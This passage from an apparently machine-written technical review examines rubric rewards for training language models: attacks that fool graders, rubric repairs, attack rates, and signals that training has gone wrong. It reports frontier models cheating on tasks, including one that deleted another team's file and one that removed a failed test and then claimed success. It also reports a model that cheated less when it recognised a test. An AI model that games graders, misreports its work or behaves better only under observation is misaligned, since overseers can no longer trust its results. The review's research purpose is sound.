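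One example shows why new criteria need such a check. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can't breathe properly, and asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. The physicians' rubric ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and the first draft did too. Gap fill then added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis. Claude had said it was, while Gemini had said it could be. After this and three other additions, Gemini's answer scored higher. Pruning removed the criterion and put Claude's answer back above Gemini's. Over all eight answers, the correlation with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after gap fill and rose to 0.925 after pruning.

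The same example suggests a problem with using pruned rubrics for training. All seven criteria that pruning removed begin with "Does not", and six were removed because a weak answer could meet them. One forbade advice that could make the situation more dangerous, such as encouraging the friend to walk or lie flat. An answer that says almost nothing meets every such prohibition, so the second pruning rule tends to remove them. According to the study, good models are unlikely to make these mistakes, which is a sound reason to drop the criteria when ranking current models. But a policy may acquire new faults during training, and a prohibition that every answer meets now will matter once the policy breaks it. In the study's other medical example, pruning kept several prohibitions, so the effect varies by task.

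The one training experiment compared two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, both trained on 1,204 HealthBench questions. The first was trained with these rubrics and the second with rubrics from the strongest rival method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. On 500 other questions, graded with the physicians' criteria, the first model scored 0.739 and the second 0.708. The first model led at every checkpoint of a run of 152 updates with no KL penalty, and it kept its lead when two other models regraded the final answers.

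This comparison tests the whole pipeline, so we don't know how much of the gain came from probing. It also relies on HealthBench's ordinary criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training raised the score on those criteria while the score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell by half. A comparison of the trained models by judges who hadn't seen a rubric would show whether something similar happened here, but *Rubricon* doesn't report one.

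### How bad a passing answer can be

Both methods use attacks to improve a rubric. An attack can also measure one. If $Q(x,y)$ is the true quality of an answer, the worst quality that still gets full marks is

$$F(R)=\min_{y:\ s(x,y;R)=1} Q(x,y)$$

A higher $F$ means a safer rubric. Nobody can search every possible answer, so $F$ may be lower than the lowest value an attacker finds.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to compare rubrics written from one viewpoint with rubrics written from five. A small Qwen model wrote both kinds of rubric for 400 questions. For the five-viewpoint rubrics, it wrote separate criteria as a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist, which were then pooled and stripped of exact duplicates. GPT-4o read each rubric and tried to write an answer that met every criterion but was otherwise as poor as possible.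 GPT-4o then rated the overall quality of the two answers to each question from 0 to 10, without seeing either rubric. If covering more viewpoints leaves fewer gaps, the answers written against the pooled rubrics should get higher ratings.

Fu and colleagues present the result as evidence that low-quality answers can satisfy rubrics written from a single viewpoint, but they describe no check that the answers passed. In one of their examples, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The first criterion in the single-viewpoint rubric requires a list of all the companies, and the answer that supposedly passes is a short overview that names Apple and Amazon. A perfect verifier would fail that answer on this criterion. The criterion is still faulty, because it requires something impossible. The pooled rubric instead gives credit for saying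 that the request is too broad and suggesting a narrower scope.

The pooled rubrics are also longer, so an attacker has to satisfy more criteria and has less room to write badly. Separating the effect of length from the effect of multiple viewpoints would require attacking a single-viewpoint rubric of the same length. Fu and colleagues made a similar comparison for preference accuracy, generating single-viewpoint rubrics five times and pooling them. On one benchmark, these rubrics reached 43.9% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the five roles, which suggests that different viewpoints add something beyond length. They did not include the pooled single-viewpoint rubrics in the attack test.

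Used as a reward, the five-role rubrics raised a small Qwen model's score on the hard HealthBench questions from 25.6 to 32.1, compared with 28.7 for the best single-viewpoint method. Nearly all the lead came from higher scores for communication and following instructions. Scores for accuracy and completeness were slightly lower than with the single-viewpoint rubrics.

### Repairs that penalise good answers

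A repair can stop an attack and still make the rubric worse. Suppose the attacker pads a contract summary with three paragraphs on a trivial clause, and the repairer adds the criterion "is no longer than 60 words". The padded summary now loses points, but so does a careful 80-word summary of a complicated contract, so a policy trained on this rubric would learn to leave out details that the reader needs.

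RubricArmor guards against this only through the reviewer's judgement. Neither acceptance condition has the verifier grade a good answer with the new rubric. A developer could add that test by keeping a few good answers to each task and accepting a repair only if every one of them scores higher than the bad answer:

$$s(x,y_{\text{good}};R')>s(x,y_{\text{bad}};R')$$

The good answers should differ from one another, or the rubric may reward one particular style. *Rubricon* reports a related failure. Its developers compared answers with an expert's and turned the differences into criteria, but those criteria required the expert's own choices.

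Repairs can also be too narrow. The criterion that places Paris in Europe catches the answer that put it in Asia, but an answer that puts Paris on the Danube would still get full marks. RubricArmor asks for repairs that also catch similar failures, which conflicts with its requirement that each criterion contain the facts needed to check it. Seven rounds can't cover every possible false statement about Paris.

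### Where a trained policy searches differently

In the e-rater study, people from several professions wrote the essays and human readers graded them. The newer methods rely on far less variety. In RubricArmor, one model fills every role except the verifier, and in the test by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4o both wrote and rated the answers. If that one model lacks the information that two drugs are dangerous together, it is unlikely to exploit the gap in the rubric as an attacker, flag the danger as a judge, or write the missing criterion as a repairer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. Using models from different companies for these roles would help to the extent that the models miss different problems.

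A prompted attacker may also exploit wording that a trained policy would never discover, because the attacker can read the rubric while the policy sees only the prompt. Fixing such a gap is harmless but may waste effort.

More seriously, the attacker misses faults that training can build up from small steps, because it needs a defect that a judge will call substantial in a single answer. A summary with one unnecessary sentence would not count as a successful attack, but if such summaries tend to score slightly higher, training will favour them at every update, and the answers may end up several times as long. The policy also carries habits from one question to another, whereas RubricArmor's attacker starts with an empty memory for each question. Yang and colleagues leave sharing defects between similar questions to future work.

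Attacks may stop succeeding because the rubric is sound or because the attacker has run out of ideas. In RubricArmor, more than half of the questions reached the limit of three rounds without an accepted change. If each round had an independent 30% chance of leading to a repair, three rounds in a row would produce none 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), so a rubric could easily leave the loop with gaps that the same attacker would have found later. A round can also end without a change because the repairer or the reviewer failed, even though the attack succeeded.

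A fairer test would be to give the finished rubrics to a new attacker, preferably a different model with many attempts, and report how often its bad answers pass. Yang and colleagues don't report this rate for RubricArmor's final rubrics.

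## How often rubrics can be beaten, and how often they are

The share of finished rubrics that a new attacker can beat is one of three rates that are easy to confuse, because each is a share of something different. Suppose a firm has 100 rubrics for contract summaries:

| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | Share of rubrics for which an attacker can write a bad answer that scores well | 20 of 100 rubrics |
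| Bad-pass rate | Share of passing answers that are bad when nobody is attacking | 30 of 1,000 passing summaries |
| Exploitation rate | Share of the credit gained in training that is undeserved | 4 of 10 points gained |

All three figures could be true of the same rubrics. An attacker needs only one exploit to beat a rubric, and a model that isn't trying to exploit the rubric may rarely produce one until training starts to reward it. The false-credit figures from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs are exploitation rates, so they don't show how many of those rubrics an attacker could have beaten.

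### Questions the evidence cannot settle

*ImpossibleRubrics* measures the attack rate for rubrics that language models write. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a question that calls for a definite answer with documents that cannot support one. In some tasks there is too little evidence, in others credible sources contradict each other, and in others the question assumes something false. An example of the last kind would be a question about the exact late-payment penalty in a contract with no penalty clause, where the honest answer is that the contract doesn't set one.

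Each task comes with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and which claims the documents don't support. The model that writes the rubric never sees it. The test then has four steps:

1. The model under test writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Its instructions don't hint that the question has no answer.
2. Claude Opus 5, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
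3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest answer from 0 to 100 under the rubric, without knowing which is which.
4. Opus 5, now acting as the checker, decides whether the attacker's answer breaks the certificate.

Write $J(a;r)$ for the score of answer $a$ under rubric $r$, $a^*$ for the attacker's answer and $a_0$ for the honest one. Let $H_c(a)$ be 1 if answer $a$ is honest by certificate $c$ and 0 if not. The study calls a rubric "exploited" if

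$$J(a^*;r)\ \ge\ J(a_0;r)\quad\text{and}\quad H_c(a^*)=0$$

This definition of a successful attack, unlike RubricArmor's, doesn't require full marks. Ties count as successes for the attacker, but only 5 of the 514 recorded successes were ties.

One task is to give a single percentage, with no hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents include no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they don't support any such percentage. But a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance. It gave another 15 points for stating one number and 15 for expressing no uncertainty. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained why the documents don't yield a probability, scored 36.

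This rubric contains wrong criteria. One rewards a false inference, and another deducts points for admitting the uncertainty that the evidence requires. Adding a criterion would be a clumsy fix, because a new penalty for unsupported percentages would have to exceed 64 points to put the honest answer ahead. One extra criterion would be enough if the problem were an omission. For example, if the rubric for the late-payment question asked only for a short answer that cites a clause, and had no criterion against making up an amount, an answer with an invented late-payment charge could score the same as the honest one.

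The study doesn't sort its other failures into these two kinds, so its attack rates include both. Wrong criteria are probably more common here than in ordinary training rubrics, because the questions require a definite answer and a model can easily copy that requirement into the rubric.

### Attack rates for eleven models

Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks, and also for the 45 hardest.

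| Model that wrote the rubrics | Attack rate, 150 tasks | Attack rate, 45 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 10–11% | 42–51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

The researchers chose the 45 tasks because the attacker had already beaten the rubrics of at least two of three reference models on each. That selection probably makes the rates in the last column too high. When Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 wrote new rubrics for the same tasks, their rates fell to about 82%, and Opus 4.8's fell to 63%. Chance also matters within a task. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and on 27 of them the attacker beat some but not all. A developer who tests one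 draft of a rubric therefore learns little about the next draft.

The rates for the 150 tasks depend on the mix of questions. For three of the Claude models, the attacker beat 52% to 60% of the rubrics when the documents held too little evidence, 16% to 24% when sources conflicted, and none when the question assumed something false. The contract question about a nonexistent penalty assumes something false, so these models would probably have written a sound rubric for it.

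For comparison, the researchers used the same deliberately poor rubric for every task. It rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. The attacker beat it on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better. The study suggests that specific criteria such as "state the threshold" can give an attacker a list of claims to make. But Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models also wrote specific criteria, and their rubrics did better than the poor one, so specific criteria don't always have this effect.

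The researchers also turned each certificate into a rubric, with an automatic zero for any unsupported claim. The attacker beat none of these 45 rubrics. Even so, the true attack rate could be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance that 45 independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^{45}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{45}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/45}\approx 6.4\%$$

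That is still far below the 36% for Opus 5's rubrics on the same tasks, but the comparison is not quite fair because the checker used the same certificates. An attack could succeed only if the judge and the checker read the same text differently, and neither would notice a mistake in the certificate itself. The result shows that someone who already knows the limits of the evidence can write a rubric that resists this attacker, though a rubric's author usually has to work out those limits alone.

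### Asking for a safer rubric

The models may have written weak rubrics because nobody told them to reward honesty about the evidence. The researchers tested this by adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the documents and penalise overclaiming, without hinting that the question had no answer.

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Attack rate, original instructions | With the safety instruction |
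|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

The instruction seems to help, but only Sonnet 5's improvement is statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correcting for testing three models. The number of beaten rubrics fell from 31 to 20 on tasks with too little evidence, but only from 27 to 23 on tasks with conflicting sources. An instruction like this should work well when the author would otherwise leave out a criterion, since it tells the author which one to add. It may help less when the author misreads the evidence and writes the misreading into a criterion.

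A rubric could also resist attacks by rewarding every refusal to answer. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction had this side effect, but they did test the original instructions on 48 questions that the documents could answer. Rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer first every time. The deliberately poor rubric also passed, so this check would detect only a serious flaw.

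### Changing only the checker

Every rate in these tables depends on what the checker counts as dishonest. The researchers tested how much by changing only the model that decided whether each attack broke the certificate. They held fixed 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, a set of attacks written by GPT-5.5 and all of Haiku's scores.

| Checker | Successful attacks | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3% |
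| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |

The rate differed more between the first and last checkers than between rubrics written by Opus 5 and those written by Sonnet 5. The attacks scored at least as high as the honest answer on 44 of the 45 tasks, so the rate depended almost entirely on whether the checker labeled the attack's answer dishonest.

Opus 5 may have been too lenient, or the other two checkers too strict. The other two also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged. Counting attacks flagged by at least two of the three gives 28, and counting those flagged by at least one gives 36. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, but all three turned out to have faults, such as a figure attributed to the wrong source, so these rejections don't show that it was too strict. Agreement among the checkers is weak evidence because they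 all read the same certificates. A person had earlier agreed with Opus 5 on 38 of 40 answers, but that person was one of the benchmark's authors and had rated different answers.

Other parts of the test mattered much less. Replacing the judge changed none of 60 verdicts, although only ten of those cases involved a dishonest answer. Replacing Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 as the attacker changed the count on the hard tasks from 16 to 15. The rates of 8% to 26% come from Opus 5, the most lenient checker of the three, so another checker would probably have produced higher rates.

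### Taking the attacker away

A rubric can have a high attack rate even if ordinary answers rarely exploit it. On 18 of the hard tasks, the researchers had a Claude Sonnet model write five answers without seeing the rubric, then picked the answer that scored highest under a rubric from Opus. For 5 tasks, none of the five answers was honest, so no rubric could have given an honest answer the top score. For the other 13, the top-scoring answer was always honest, though with so few tasks the true failure rate could be as high as 21%.

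Overall, the chosen answer was dishonest on 28% of the tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. So a rubric can improve the choice between ordinary answers even on tasks where an attacker often beats it. But choosing among five answers is a much weaker test of a rubric than reinforcement learning.

The experiment also shows why the bad-pass rate is not a property of the rubric alone. Suppose a share $b$ of a model's answers are bad, the rubric passes a bad answer with probability $m$, and it passes a good one with probability $h$. Then

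$$\text{bad-pass rate}=\frac{b\,m}{b\,m+(1-b)\,h}$$

Suppose a rubric passes every good answer and half of the bad ones. If 10% of a model's answers are bad, about 5% of the passing answers will be bad. If half of its answers are bad, that figure rises to 33% with the same rubric.

### Code that passes its tests

A software test suite is close to a rubric. Each test is a pass-or-fail criterion, and a solution usually counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The computer that runs the tests makes almost no verifier errors, so by the perfect-verifier test, a bad solution that passes reveals a fault in the tests, usually that one is missing or loosely written.

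METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automatic grader runs tests on each proposed fix, or patch. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, where they decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

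That estimate allows for inconsistent reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and they accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This treats the human patches as good and assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, a rate of 34% would mean that only 41% were good, since

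$$\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.68-0.10}\approx 0.41$$

After the adjustment, the automatic grader scored the models on the benchmark an average of 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. The maintainers' pickiness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. When METR also counted every patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptance, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models' scores were again about half of what the automatic grader gave them.

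Some of the rejected patches had failures that the tests should have caught: they didn't solve the reported problem, or they solved it but broke something else. Many others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't cover. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of patches that passed the tests rose sharply, and so did the share that passed without solving the problem. This is consistent with newer models being better at satisfying tests than at fixing software, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it.

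These rejections don't show that the models couldn't do acceptable work. They had one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review, and METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. In an earlier, similar comparison, METR tested one model on 18 much larger tasks, but its own staff reviewed the work.

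Tests can also fail a good solution. OpenAI found this when it examined coding benchmarks, and explains that tests from a real project may be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. People had already screened many such tests out of SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 of its problems, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

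Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. That figure can be right even if maintainers would reject half of the passing patches, because a solvable task can still have tests that a poor patch passes. Checking only whether a benchmark's tasks are valid will therefore miss most of the problem METR measured.

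### How often frontier models cheat

The patches that METR's maintainers rejected may have been honest attempts. Other researchers measure how often a model takes a shortcut that plainly defeats the purpose of a task. They usually report this as a share of all runs, including failed ones, so their figures are not bad-pass rates. The figures also reflect the model's tendency to use loopholes more than the number of loopholes in the grader.

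On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such measurements. Its reward-hacking test puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a run counts as cheating if the model tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One model, which had to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. A grader that measured only the free space would have omitted this harm and given the model full marks.

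Some of the figures below come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than competitors"), a 2026 Ukrainian news report from InternetUA.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
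| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a low figure can hide a loophole that a model uses reliably. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

The same model can also score very differently on another benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post that describes its results as very tentative, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on another benchmark with planted loopholes. Opus 5.5, which tied with Fable in Gray Swan's test, cheated about three times as often. In one especially tempting environment, Fable cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If Fable behaves better when it recognises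 a test, any test it recognises will understate how often it cheats.

Tasks in computer security have produced higher rates. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on such tasks and found that all of them cheated. Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models in *Every Model Cheats* and found cheating in 37.1% of their passes, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit of successful runs.

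When models work together, one agent's discovery of an exploit can determine how often the whole group cheats. Google DeepMind asked 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes how one agent found a fault in the grader and the trick spread within 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating.

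### What counts as cheating, and who notices

Measured rates of reward hacking also depend on how clearly the rules are stated. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to beat a strong chess program. Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability" to play, and it secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang changed the phrase to "your own reasoning", it used the engine in 1 game out of 10. Hoang concludes that Astra may have misunderstood the rule in the original test rather than knowingly broken it. A reader, Brendan Long, replied that people who use AI for practical work can't try many wordings to find the one that produces the behaviour they intend.

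NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that a score is misleading if the solution gets around what the evaluator meant to test, whether the model misunderstood the task or cheated. The same holds for a rubric reward.

Counting reward hacks also requires detecting them. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of doing this in programming tasks. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added very little. Reading a model's reasoning also helps, but not always. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a study of 13 frontier models cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), 72% of the reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit justification, so more than a quarter did not. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judgement by planting loopholes whose use a program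 can detect. This makes the count reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

Records of ordinary work contain no temptations set up by researchers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) searched 8,600 real programming sessions and found that the model seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, it deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Such claims resemble the false assurances of compliance that some rubric-trained models learned to write.

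A low rate of reward hacking can also come from reward-seeking rather than honesty. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could write code merely to satisfy the tests but does not, because it reasons that a grader would probably catch this.

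## Finding omissions while training runs

A test before training covers only the untrained policy. Invented terms might appear in 1% of the contract summaries at first and in half of them a few hundred updates later, as training on the three-criterion rubric makes the summaries longer.

Training can also produce failures that nobody would think to test for, so attacking and repairing a rubric beforehand won't close every gap. Someone writing a chemistry rubric, for example, is unlikely to expect answers that switch language halfway through. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tell their system to check for such switches, and one criterion it wrote for a chemistry question requires a consistent language throughout.

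### Writing criteria from the policy's own answers

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for their method, OnlineRubrics, with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues count as a merit. The other adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which they consider accurate but irrelevant. A reader who compares the two answers can see this difference and write a criterion for it.

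OnlineRubrics automates that comparison. For each prompt in a training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions also ask it to look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric.
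3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The verifier grades the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The instructions forbid o3-mini from adding criteria that aren't based on one of the two answers, so it misses any fault that both share. If every summary leaves out the termination fee, comparing summaries won't reveal the omission. The previous step's policy also has nearly all of the current policy's faults, whereas the starting model has none of those that training introduced.

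### How far an omission can bend an update

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on how much missing criteria can distort a training step. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, some on criteria in the rubric and some on criteria that it lacks. Write $Y$ for the missing part of that sum, $w_I$ for the weights of the missing criteria, $g_U$ for the update direction under the true reward and $g_R$ for the direction under the rubric. Their proof gives

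$$\|g_U-g_R\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to its parameters $\theta$. The last factor, $\|w_I\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that adding true criteria to the rubric lowers the limit.

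The middle expression shows why an omission can become dangerous during training. Suppose the contract rubric should have a criterion against invented terms, with a weight of 5, but lacks it. If 1% of summaries contain an invented term, the standard deviation of $Y$ is $5\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\approx0.5$. If half of the summaries contain one, the standard deviation is 2.5. The missing weight is still 5, but the possible distortion is about five times as large.

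This is an upper limit, so the actual distortion may be much smaller. The argument also assumes that each added criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. A wrong criterion would add its own error.

### What OnlineRubrics achieved

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,500 everyday prompts with rubrics written by people. The table gives its win rates on AlpacaEval and, in the last column, how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging without a rubric, preferred its answers to the starting model's. To count as a win in that column, an answer must be chosen in both orders of presentation, so the starting model wins only 39% of the time against itself.

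| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 39.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 62.2 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 59.1 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 64.9 |
| Plus OnlineRubrics, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 67.6 |
| Plus OnlineRubrics, compared with previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 68.2 |

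The human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. OnlineRubrics kept a gain of 2 to 3 points after the adjustment, so the comparisons seem to have revealed something useful that the human writers left out. A fixed set of general criteria, which needs no comparisons during training, did nearly as well on the adjusted measure.

OnlineRubrics did less well in a later test in medicine. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two Qwen3 models, then tested them on the hard HealthBench questions. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.92, compared with 15.82 when trained on the fixed expert rubrics and 12.62 before any reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.23 with OnlineRubrics and 20.47 with the fixed rubrics. These were single runs by researchers proposing a rival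 method, but they show that adding criteria during training can do harm.

### Three other ways to change the rubric

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) trained a model to write research reports from web searches. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read all the sampled reports on a question and the search results behind them. It then wrote positive criteria for new strengths and negative criteria for common faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise. Training without these evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points.

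To limit the cost of grading, the system deletes any evolving criterion on which all the current reports score the same, since it provides no learning signal for GRPO at that step. But once the policy stops copying text, the system deletes the criterion against copying, and copying can return without a penalty until GPT-4.1 detects it again. The system would also delete a criterion against a fault that every report has.

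In EvoRubrics, the model that writes the rubrics is trained alongside the policy. It earns reward for rubrics that separate the policy's answers, cover different topics and resemble an expert's rubric. It also earns reward if the policy can use its rubric to revise an answer and score higher on the expert's. The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 20.80 on the hard HealthBench questions, 5 points more than with fixed expert rubrics. A version with a frozen rubric writer also beat the fixed rubrics, so training the writer explains only part of the gain. Two of the writer's four rewards depend on the expert's rubric, which should keep its criteria sensible but provides little incentive to add what the expert overlooked.

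Other systems of this kind offer some evidence that changing rubrics can fill gaps. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method despite its name, started one medical run with expert rubrics and added criteria found in the policy's answers. The final score was 44.64, compared with 41.83 for the expert rubrics alone. *EvoLM* (2026) measured how much of its rubrics consisted of criteria that check explicit constraints, often with words such as "avoids" or "excludes". These made up 17.2% to 20.3% of the rubrics from trained writers and 7.7% of those from an untrained one. The increase is in a useful direction because rubrics usually give such criteria little weight.

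*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) adjusts the weights and wording of criteria but keeps the original requirements. A model uses the policy's answers to propose a clearer wording for one criterion. The system accepts the change if it improves agreement with a panel of stronger judges on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is the same. Combined with checks that the answer supports each credit, these revisions raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a static judge. MetaRubric can repair underspecified criteria and reduce verifier errors, but its rules prevent it from adding a missing requirement.

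Its final rubric was also a poor reward when used alone. A 4-billion-parameter model retrained on it scored 9.04 for accuracy on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 10.56 after ordinary training with a static judge and 13.02 with the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria emphasised late in training address the errors a policy makes at that stage and may be less useful to a model early in training. Each figure comes from one run.

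### Warning signals that rely on the same rubric

All these methods change the reward, but a developer also needs to know when a run has started to go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no verifier, called the self-internalization gap. A policy that has learned what its rubrics reward should write nearly the same answers whether or not it can see them. At regular points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues show the current policy the rubric $C$ for each of 300 prompts and sample ten answers per prompt. They then compute how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric. For an answer $o$ of $|o|$ tokens to prompt $x$, the gap is

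$$\Delta=\frac{\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}$$

averaged over all the answers. If the log-probability per token averages −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns, the gap should rise towards zero.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of stronger models. Both rise during training, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence than the correlation. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising until about the end, so it didn't show that the policy had stopped improving.

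But the panel applies the same rubric, so the correlation shows that the gap can detect verifier error, not that it can detect omissions. The three-criterion contract rubric gives a policy no information about invented terms. In the strong-verifier medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

*Rubric Dropout* uses a different gap, the difference between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores for the same answers. In an ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training judge's score on the hard HealthBench questions rose to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points over the run. Both judges apply HealthBench's criteria, so the gap also measures verifier error.

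The stronger judge's score can show more than the gap because HealthBench's rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics. The score would also fall if training damaged a quality that HealthBench lists and the training rubrics omit. Such an omission should lower both judges' scores, provided both can recognise the fault, while a policy that fools only the training judge should lower only the stronger judge's score. Here only the stronger judge's score fell, so verifier error probably explains at least part of the decline. An omission may also have contributed, since a weak judge can miss a fault even when a criterion describes it.

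The study's remedy is to leave a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model when the method drops about half of the criteria:

| Training and test | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
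|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
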